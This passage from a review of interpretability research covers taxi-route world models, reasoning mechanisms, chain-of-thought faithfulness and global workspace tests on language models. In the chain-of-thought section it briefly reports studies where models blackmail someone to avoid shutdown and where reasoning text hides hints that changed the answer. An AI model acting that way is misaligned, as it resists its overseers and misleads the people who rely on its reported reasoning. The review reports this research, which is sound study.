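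| Silent slip | 24% | The true feature is strongest, but others add support for illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The true signal is very weak and an almost unrelated feature takes over | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride appears along with a noisy position | 74% |

The researchers could also cause the network to make illegal moves by weakening the position signal and adding noise to states in which it had the right position.

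Many slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. A network that confuses two of them will usually still make a legal move, and it can then use the record of recent positions to correct the mistake. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. It offers another interpretation of what Vafa and colleagues found in Othello, where networks grouped boards by their legal moves. In a smaller taxi network, such grouping appeared early in training, before the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart, and most of the grouping remained after the network learned to do so. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still represent each state separately.

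The researchers then tried to repair the network by adding the true intersection's feature after every move.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This supports their diagnosis, because the network navigates better when it has a clearer signal of its position. The repair isn't practical, because someone has to supply the right position. More than a quarter of the detour rides and almost a third of the compression pairs also still fail, so either the repair is crude or losing the position is only part of the problem.

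### Correct position, low compression

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the same, correct intersection from the network at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they checked, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, in the continuations of the routes. A low compression score therefore does not necessarily mean that the network fails to recognise that two routes have led to the same place.

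To show this, they kept the same 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination.

| Distance to the destination (moves) | Typical length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The position at the end of both routes was correct in 99.8 percent of cases across all distances. The score fell because the network had to make long rides to distant places, where it lost track of its position, and one bad move in 30 continuations fails a pair. Length alone does not explain the drop, since the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167 over the last three rows, where the continuations are about equally long.

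This explanation fits less well with the results for a smaller network, which Beckmann and colleagues trained on the same random walks for longer. It lost its place about a third as often as the large one, but its compression score was practically the same, at 0.523. Something besides lost positions must therefore affect the score. The networks may give some legal turns probabilities close to the 1 percent threshold, so that small differences between the two routes push them above or below it.

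Training can also make the position more reliable. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that predicting the next token does little to make a transformer summarise the past, because attention lets it look up any earlier token. They add a second objective, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. They prove that if the transformer meets both objectives perfectly, its activations at each position contain everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. A taxi network trained this way lost track of its position less than half as often as the same network with ordinary training. A probe predicted the next intersection correctly 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for ordinary training, but the compression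 score rose only from 0.523 to 0.556.

### What the dispute settles

Vafa and colleagues define a world model by behaviour. A network has recovered the environment if the sequences it allows are exactly the legal ones, and their scores measure how far it falls short. Beckmann and colleagues use two conditions from philosophy, that the network's representations share the structure of the environment and that the network exploits them. The random-walk network fails the first definition but largely satisfies the second. The two groups agree on what the network does. The later study obtained nearly the same compression score as the earlier one and found that the network makes illegal moves and performs poorly with heavy detours.

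The reanalysis does refute one inference, that the incoherent map Vafa and colleagues drew shows what the random-walk network has stored. The map is a fair picture of the routes the network produces under difficult conditions. Overly flexible alignment maps are also unlikely to explain the evidence for the stored map, because the researchers found the intersection features by simple averaging and did not optimise them to produce the desired moves.

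The original verdict is much better supported for the other two taxi networks. Using the same averages, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7 percent of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1 percent in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. The probes for streets were right 23.5 and 12.2 percent of the time, respectively. Both networks had a working goal compass, which may explain how they found such good routes without a good map. A trained probe decoded position in the shortest-path network far more accurately than the averages did, but teleportation edits based on the probe worked less well. Here again, the information is present, but there is no clear evidence that the network uses it in that form.

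Which definition is better depends on the goal. Someone who needs directions cares whether the routes are valid, and a perfect internal map helps little if the network can't use it reliably. Someone who wants to know why the network fails, or how to fix it, needs the internal account, because a bad map and a weak position signal need different fixes. Vafa and colleagues also hoped that such networks could reveal the structure of environments nobody has mapped. The reanalysis doesn't show how to do that, since the researchers needed the real map to know which activations to average.

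Beckmann and colleagues propose studying separate capacities, such as representing places, keeping track of position and choosing a direction, instead of asking whether a network has a world model. This describes the taxi networks better than a yes or no, because the same network can be good at one capacity and poor at another. Behavioural tests are still needed, because testing the network on unusual rides revealed the failures that the reanalysis explains.

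### From taxis to general language models

These networks were trained on sequences from very simple environments. The taxi's environment has a finite number of states, every move has one definite result, and the tokens describe only that environment. Ordinary text describes many situations at once, often incompletely or falsely. The experiments show that predicting the next token can produce a representation of the environment and that the network can use it, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in a model trained on general text.

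In both Othello and Manhattan, networks learned more about the environment from random moves than from skilled ones, and this effect may carry over to large language models. Dataset size is probably not the main reason, although the random datasets were larger. In Manhattan, the random-walk network did much better than the noisy shortest-path network despite training on fewer tokens, 4.7 billion against about 8.4 billion, counting repeated passes. Random moves reach situations that experts avoid. People also write with a purpose, so text may leave similar gaps, though a large language model sees far more varied material than a record of efficient taxi rides.

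There is less direct evidence from general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when given pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently for only 21 percent of pairs. The other models scored between 8 and 53 percent. Each pair required up to ten judgements, so one mistake could fail it. But if mistakes were independent, GPT-4 would have had to get about 14 percent of judgements wrong to score this low. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

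The orbit study also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from 2025. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system the force depends only on the distance from the star, so a physicist who recognised the pattern could fill in the rest. Most of the models' predictions were poor, and none followed Newton's law. All three models had certainly read about Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

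Studies of the internals of language models give more favourable evidence of world models, at least for short stories. One example is the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, though these retrieve facts only when a question arrives, while the taxi network updates its position after every move. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others, which found that language models can form representations of something new from their prompt but sometimes fail to use them when a task requires them.

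## By what mechanisms do language models reason?

Researchers who ask whether language models can reason don't always define reasoning the same way. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a goal that is new to the reasoner. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) counts any sequence of valid steps that reaches the goal. A short program that solves one kind of puzzle reasons by the second definition, but arguably not by the first. Researchers can more easily test specific hypotheses about how a model gets its answers, such as which of several possible methods it uses to add 36 and 59.

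| Hypothesis | How the model adds 36 and 59 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Retrieves the answer to this sum or a very similar one | Equal accuracy on common and rare sums |
| Heuristics | Combines rough clues, such as "about 90" and "ends in 5" | Disabling the neurons that carry the clues does no special harm |
| General procedure | Adds the units, carries the one, adds the tens | Accuracy that varies between sums with the same number of steps |
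| Mixture | Uses different methods for different sums | The same parts of the model matter in the same way for every sum |

### Maths problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 school maths problems, and models may have seen its questions in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on these. They also wrote some versions with extra steps and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

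| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

If a model relied on remembering the original questions, changing the numbers should lower its score. Most models scored lower on the new versions, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The new versions had slightly larger numbers, but this is unlikely to explain the drops, because the two models the researchers checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

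Chance may explain some of these drops, however. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 96 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and o1-preview's drop was 3.3 points. The researchers' significance test treated the original score as exact. They concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the test some critics prefer, which allows for uncertainty in both scores.

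The effect of the irrelevant clause is far too large to be chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of 190, but o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

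This is good evidence of a heuristic, but the heuristic may affect only which numbers the model uses. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model could learn to use every number it is given and still do the arithmetic by a general procedure. Some of the altered questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated ones.

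These models are from 2024 or earlier. Štefánik and colleagues have since made similar changes to olympiad problems. Rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 percent, and adding typos to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 percent. They present these as examples of large drops, not as averages. The best current models correctly answered nearly all of the easier questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try. Familiar versions of a question still sometimes misled models on this exam, but recall explained few of the mistakes.

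### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the length of a problem instead of its wording. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

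Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point their reasoning also got shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that these models lack general problem-solving abilities for planning.

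Critics raised two main objections. The first concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat and only some groups may be left together. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that models had received zero on cases with no solution, because six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

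*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can require 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has many solutions and the smaller one has few, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

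The second objection was that models run out of space. Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. The corrected version of Lawsen's paper acknowledges that the collapse comes well below that number. It suggests instead that models stop early, and cites one that broke off its list to avoid making the answer too long. This may sometimes happen, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still failed from about eight disks.

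Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is compatible with the original results, because writing down a procedure is different from carrying it out for hundreds of steps. Many textbooks also include the program, so the models may have recalled it.

In 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested later models on nine puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse on the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro collapsed there but did best at Boolean satisfiability, a puzzle that requires setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. It solved this puzzle up to level six, while most of the others failed from level three. The researchers counted an answer that ran out of tokens as a collapse and did not raise the token limit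 for harder puzzles, so the limit may explain some of the failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so these thresholds are probably out of date.

### Why a collapse may not reveal the mechanism

Utsho and colleagues expect a model that follows a genuine algorithm to get worse gradually, and they interpret a sudden collapse as a sign of heuristics. But their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this. If each move is correct with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect solution is:

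P(success) = *p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

A solver that follows the right procedure and slips on 1 percent of moves would do as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This also explains why asking for a few moves at a time might not help, since every move still has to be right. However, a constant error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 with twelve.

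Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the slips come from attention. At each step the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but it gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over a long text, and the model outputs a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length *c* is:

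accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly. It is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200.

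Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a simple algorithm and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve the formula predicted. They conclude that accumulated noise, rather than a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse.

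The fit is good, but many processes would produce a curve that starts flat and then falls. A version of the formula in which the errors are less correlated fitted about as well. Testing the explanation directly would require reducing the attention to irrelevant tokens inside a model and checking whether accuracy rises. The closest experiment changed the prompt instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to multiply numbers by writing them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, and it did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

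Knowing which kind of error comes first would also help. *LEAD* (2026) has models write the resulting position after every move, so researchers can tell a bad move from a good move followed by a mistake about where the disks are.

### Addition inside the model

Interventions can test these hypotheses more directly, and researchers have used them most on addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that models combine many simple heuristics. In Llama 3 8B and other models, they found neurons that respond to particular patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the most support. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a given sum reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other neurons.

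Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed something more orderly. They found that models represent a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

*a* → (*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with *T* = 10 records the last digit. On it, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of numbers that end in 5. To test whether models use this representation, the researchers fitted it to the activations and patched in the fitted version. This affected the answer almost as much as patching in the original activations. They did not determine exactly how the MLPs combine the two numbers.

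The two accounts are compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, but in the second it could also be detecting a position on the circle. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, whether the model has one algorithm or many small rules depends partly on the level of description.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division of labour in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method people learn at school. The researchers found no sign of that method in the model's activity. This is evidence against the general procedure in the table above, but only for short sums that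 the model answers immediately.

### Tracking swaps and following abstract rules

Other tasks provide better evidence for general procedures. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a few objects after a series of swaps. Like Othello-GPT, these models have too few layers to update the order after every swap in a long series. They could instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so that eight swaps take only three rounds.

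They used probes and activation patching to compare this hypothesis with others, and found that models consistently learned one of two algorithms. The first combines swaps in groups, as described. The second starts by working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combines groups of swaps to choose among the rest. Models that learned the first algorithm tended to generalise better. The researchers could steer a model towards either algorithm by first training it on a related task. They trained these transformers specifically for the task, so we don't know how often ordinary language models use either algorithm.

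Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied models without such training in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A typical prompt shows groups of words that follow a rule, such as "dog cup dog" and "pen sun pen", and then an incomplete group, "hat box". The right answer is "hat", because the third word repeats the first. The researchers hypothesised that three kinds of attention head work in sequence:

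1. **Symbol abstraction heads** replace each word with a variable, so that "dog cup dog" becomes A B A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads** use the earlier groups to predict which variable comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads** find the word that this variable stands for in the current group.

To test whether attention heads in Llama 3 70B carry variables or words, researchers patched the heads' outputs from one prompt into another with a different rule. They chose the prompts so that transplanting a variable would lead to a different answer from transplanting a word. The early and middle heads carried variables, while the later heads carried words. Recall of particular words can't explain this result. But the rules were very simple, and the result doesn't show that the model uses the same heads for, say, a legal argument.

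### Steps that the model does not write down

A model can also take an intermediate step without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. To find candidate steps, the researchers built a more interpretable copy of the model, made of features that stand for recognisable concepts, and traced which features influenced the answer. These included features for Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

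This is strong evidence for the two-step account, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce California's capital. But the researchers also found a weaker, direct pathway from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes at once.

They found that the same model plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began, whereas a model that chose each word without looking ahead should activate them only near the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it ended the line with "green" and changed the middle to fit.

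These are successful cases. The researchers said that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later studies suggest that such planning is less common in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They looked for features that represent a later word and affect the words before it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" rather than "a". The larger models planned in this way more often. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the largest seldom planned far ahead.

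### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may use this text to reach its answer, or it may have already settled on an answer and be writing a justification. Researchers can test which is happening by changing the text and letting the model continue.

| Change to the reasoning | If the text produces the answer | If the text only justifies it |
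|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake | The mistake carries through to the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | Accuracy falls to the level without reasoning | Accuracy stays the same |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made all three changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Filler gave no benefit over answering immediately, so extra tokens alone did not explain how the reasoning helped.

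The effects of inserting a mistake or deleting a step can be hard to interpret, because the model may correct the mistake or repeat the deleted step later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) therefore lets the model replace its own sentences. It stops the reasoning before a sentence, has the model continue many times, and compares the answers with those the model gives when the sentence is kept. For example, if the model answers "42" in 80 of 100 continuations with the sentence and in 30 of 100 without it, the sentence raises the chance of that answer by 50 percentage points. The paper found that a few sentences had most of the influence, especially ones that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

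*Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, found that edits written by experimenters had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model generated itself. A weak effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter. In scenarios where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, even though self-preservation looks like the obvious motive.

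Written reasoning can also omit factors that affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

Results from 2026 consistently show that the reasoning text matters more for some tasks than for others. For example, reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort hurt its performance on mathematical tasks but hardly affected it on visual ones. This shows that reasoning helps, but not which parts of the reasoning are responsible.

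Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object to calling this text thought. In their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, they argue that training usually rewards a correct final answer whether or not the steps before it make sense, so a model could learn to produce text that makes the right answer more likely but doesn't describe how the model reached it. They also worry that fluent reasoning makes people trust wrong answers.

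*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, supports part of this argument. The researchers trained small transformers to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. The models sometimes found the right path after writing invalid steps. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well, and sometimes did better on new kinds of maze.

This shows that intermediate text can be useful without being a correct derivation. It doesn't show that large models usually reason this way, since these networks were small and had never learned ordinary language. If changing a number in a model's working changes its answer to match, the model is using the content of that text. The objection is stronger against treating the text as a complete account of the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would have convinced most readers, but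 it didn't match the model's internal computation.

### Several mechanisms in one model

The mixture hypothesis fits this evidence best. Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital by two routes at once. Raju and Netrapalli found signs of a mixture in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy on ordinary addition did not follow their curve. They suspected it used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they made it work through the digits with one fixed algorithm, its accuracy followed the curve. This supports their explanation, though they did not look inside the model.

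Nainani and colleagues (2025) compared planning across tasks and models in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 2B wrote rhymes without planning the final word. On simple programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

A single account of how language models reason would have to ignore differences between models, tasks and even inputs to the same task. How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers is not evidence that it recalls facts by combining rough clues, and the attention heads that Llama 3 70B uses for word patterns don't show that it can plan.

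The internal studies of arithmetic, word patterns, capitals and rhymes are also limited because they explain only how a model chooses its next few words, usually in a single pass through its layers. Current models solve hard problems by writing thousands of tokens, and each token becomes input for the next pass. A model could use heuristics within every pass and still carry out a general procedure over the whole text, much as a person can do long multiplication using memorised times tables.

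## What has been found by testing theories of human cognition on language models?

Theories of human cognition are a useful source of hypotheses about language models because they usually predict a pattern of results, not just a score. If people reason about everyday events in a particular way, they should find some questions harder than others, and a model that reasons the same way should have trouble with the same questions. In the four cases below, the hypothesis comes from a theory about people, whereas the lookback experiments on belief tracking took only their task from psychology.

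### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Many cognitive scientists think that people predict everyday events with world models that represent a relation separately from the things it relates. For example, someone who knows that turning around doesn't change whether a landmark is to their north should answer correctly for any landmark. A rival view is that people match the whole situation to familiar patterns, so an irrelevant detail can change their answer. Critics often call language models mere pattern matchers and contrast them with people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested that contrast. If both people and models match patterns, they should make similar mistakes, and the parts of a model that respond to irrelevant details should be the ones that make it resemble people.

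They wrote 433 questions, each with two possible answers, in 11 categories. One question was "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali". Some questions asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. They collected answers from 142 people and 46 models. People were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The table shows the logit difference between the right and wrong answers for Gemma 4 12B, the model that resembled people most. The difference is negative when the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

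| Type of question | People correct | Gemma's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |
| Compass directions, distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Front, back, left and right, nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
| Front, back, left and right, distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action leaves the object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |

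Across all 22 combinations of category and question form, the two measures correlated at 0.89. People in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

Changing a single word could change most people's answers. Told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly said the coffee gets colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1 percent said the stew gets colder. Gemma's answers to such variants had a correlation of 0.40 with people's.

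Stronger models were more accurate but less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often made. Gemma 4 12B got 61 percent.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the source of the resemblance by patching the attention heads (which the paper often calls neurons) one at a time. For each question, they wrote three variants that change the relation and therefore the answer, such as "South" for "North", and three that change only an irrelevant detail, such as a mountain for a painting. They then patched in a head's activation from each variant and measured how much the logit difference changed. A head counts as content-sensitive if changing the irrelevant details has the larger effect, and as abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation does.

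Gemma had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive attention heads. Ablating the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the correlation with people's accuracy, but ablating the most abstraction-sensitive ones reduced it less than ablating random heads did. The researchers found the same pattern across 15 models. They conclude that the models respond like people because of pattern matching.

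However, ablating the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than the other ablations did. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt more of the later computation, and the random heads were not chosen from the same layers. Some of the lost resemblance could therefore come from general damage to the models. Comparing each set with random heads from the same layers would help show whether it does.

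People may also have made their mistakes by misreading the story rather than by misunderstanding heat. Readers usually assume that a story mentions a stove for a reason, and people heat stew on stoves, so they may have supposed that Ali was about to warm the stew. A model trained on human writing could easily learn the same habit. This explanation is consistent with content mattering, but it leaves open whether people use a world model once they have interpreted the story.

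The details don't always matter in the way the researchers suggest, either. They propose that Chicago brings to mind an outdoor scene in which compass directions make sense, while a painting suggests a room, so nearby objects should be easier for questions about left and right. The researchers write in their discussion that they were, but their averages show the opposite.

### Looking for a global workspace

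Most of what the brain does, such as keeping our balance or working out the grammar of a sentence, happens without our awareness. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains why we become aware of some information. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, specialised brain systems work in parallel and largely in isolation. When information enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, the brain broadcasts it to all these systems, and the person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

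If a language model has something similar, a small set of its representations should have all these uses, while routine processing should not depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started with the ability to report and looked for representations of words the model might say at some point, even if it is not about to say them.

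Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token position and later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records such effects. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

They then apply the model's usual last step, where *W*_U is the matrix that produces the logits:

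lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of words. A direction might promote "eight" on one prompt only because the answer to that prompt is a number of legs. Averaging over many unrelated prompts keeps the directions that promote a word in general. The lens isn't fitted to any of the study's tasks, so unlike a flexible alignment map, it can't have learned to do them.

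The lens gives each token a direction in the residual stream at each layer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for activations that combine a few of these directions, usually up to 25. To replace one concept with another, they measure how strongly an activation points along each of the two words' directions, swap the two strengths, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Five properties of the workspace

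| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model picks a sport, and the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Control | The model copies an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits | "Orange" tops the lens's list in several layers |
| Reasoning | The researchers swap an unstated step, such as "spider" for "ant" | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
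| Flexible use | The same swap of "France" for "China" on questions about capitals, languages and continents | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | The researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | The model names the wrong language but still continues the passage in Spanish |

The first result is not very surprising, because the lens is designed to find directions that affect what the model says. In a better test, the researchers used representations they had found without the lens, by averaging the model's activations when a user asked about a concept. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5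 percent for swapping the remainder, even though they scaled both changes to the same size.

They ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the model's representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a test of 90 such prompts, using representations found without the lens, swapping the J-space part produced the matching answer 61 percent of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28 percent of the time. The success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

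Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent in the median case, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. If the direction for "ant" worked only because it contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

The selectivity results are the most distinctive evidence for the theory, because they show that the same information sometimes passes through the J-space and sometimes doesn't. For example, a model that continues a text with lines of equal length has to track how many characters it has written. When Claude only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and the same swap changed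 the answer from 46 to 65.

### What was lost when the workspace was suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token position, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a range of layers, but kept the direction for any word the model was about to output. On questions that require an unstated step, the strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy from almost perfect to near zero. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies, sonnet writing and cipher decoding fell below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The ablation barely affected sentiment classification, grammar judgments, multiple-choice questions or finding answers in a passage.

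Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the theory, since a model that has written down an intermediate result no longer needs to hold it in the workspace.

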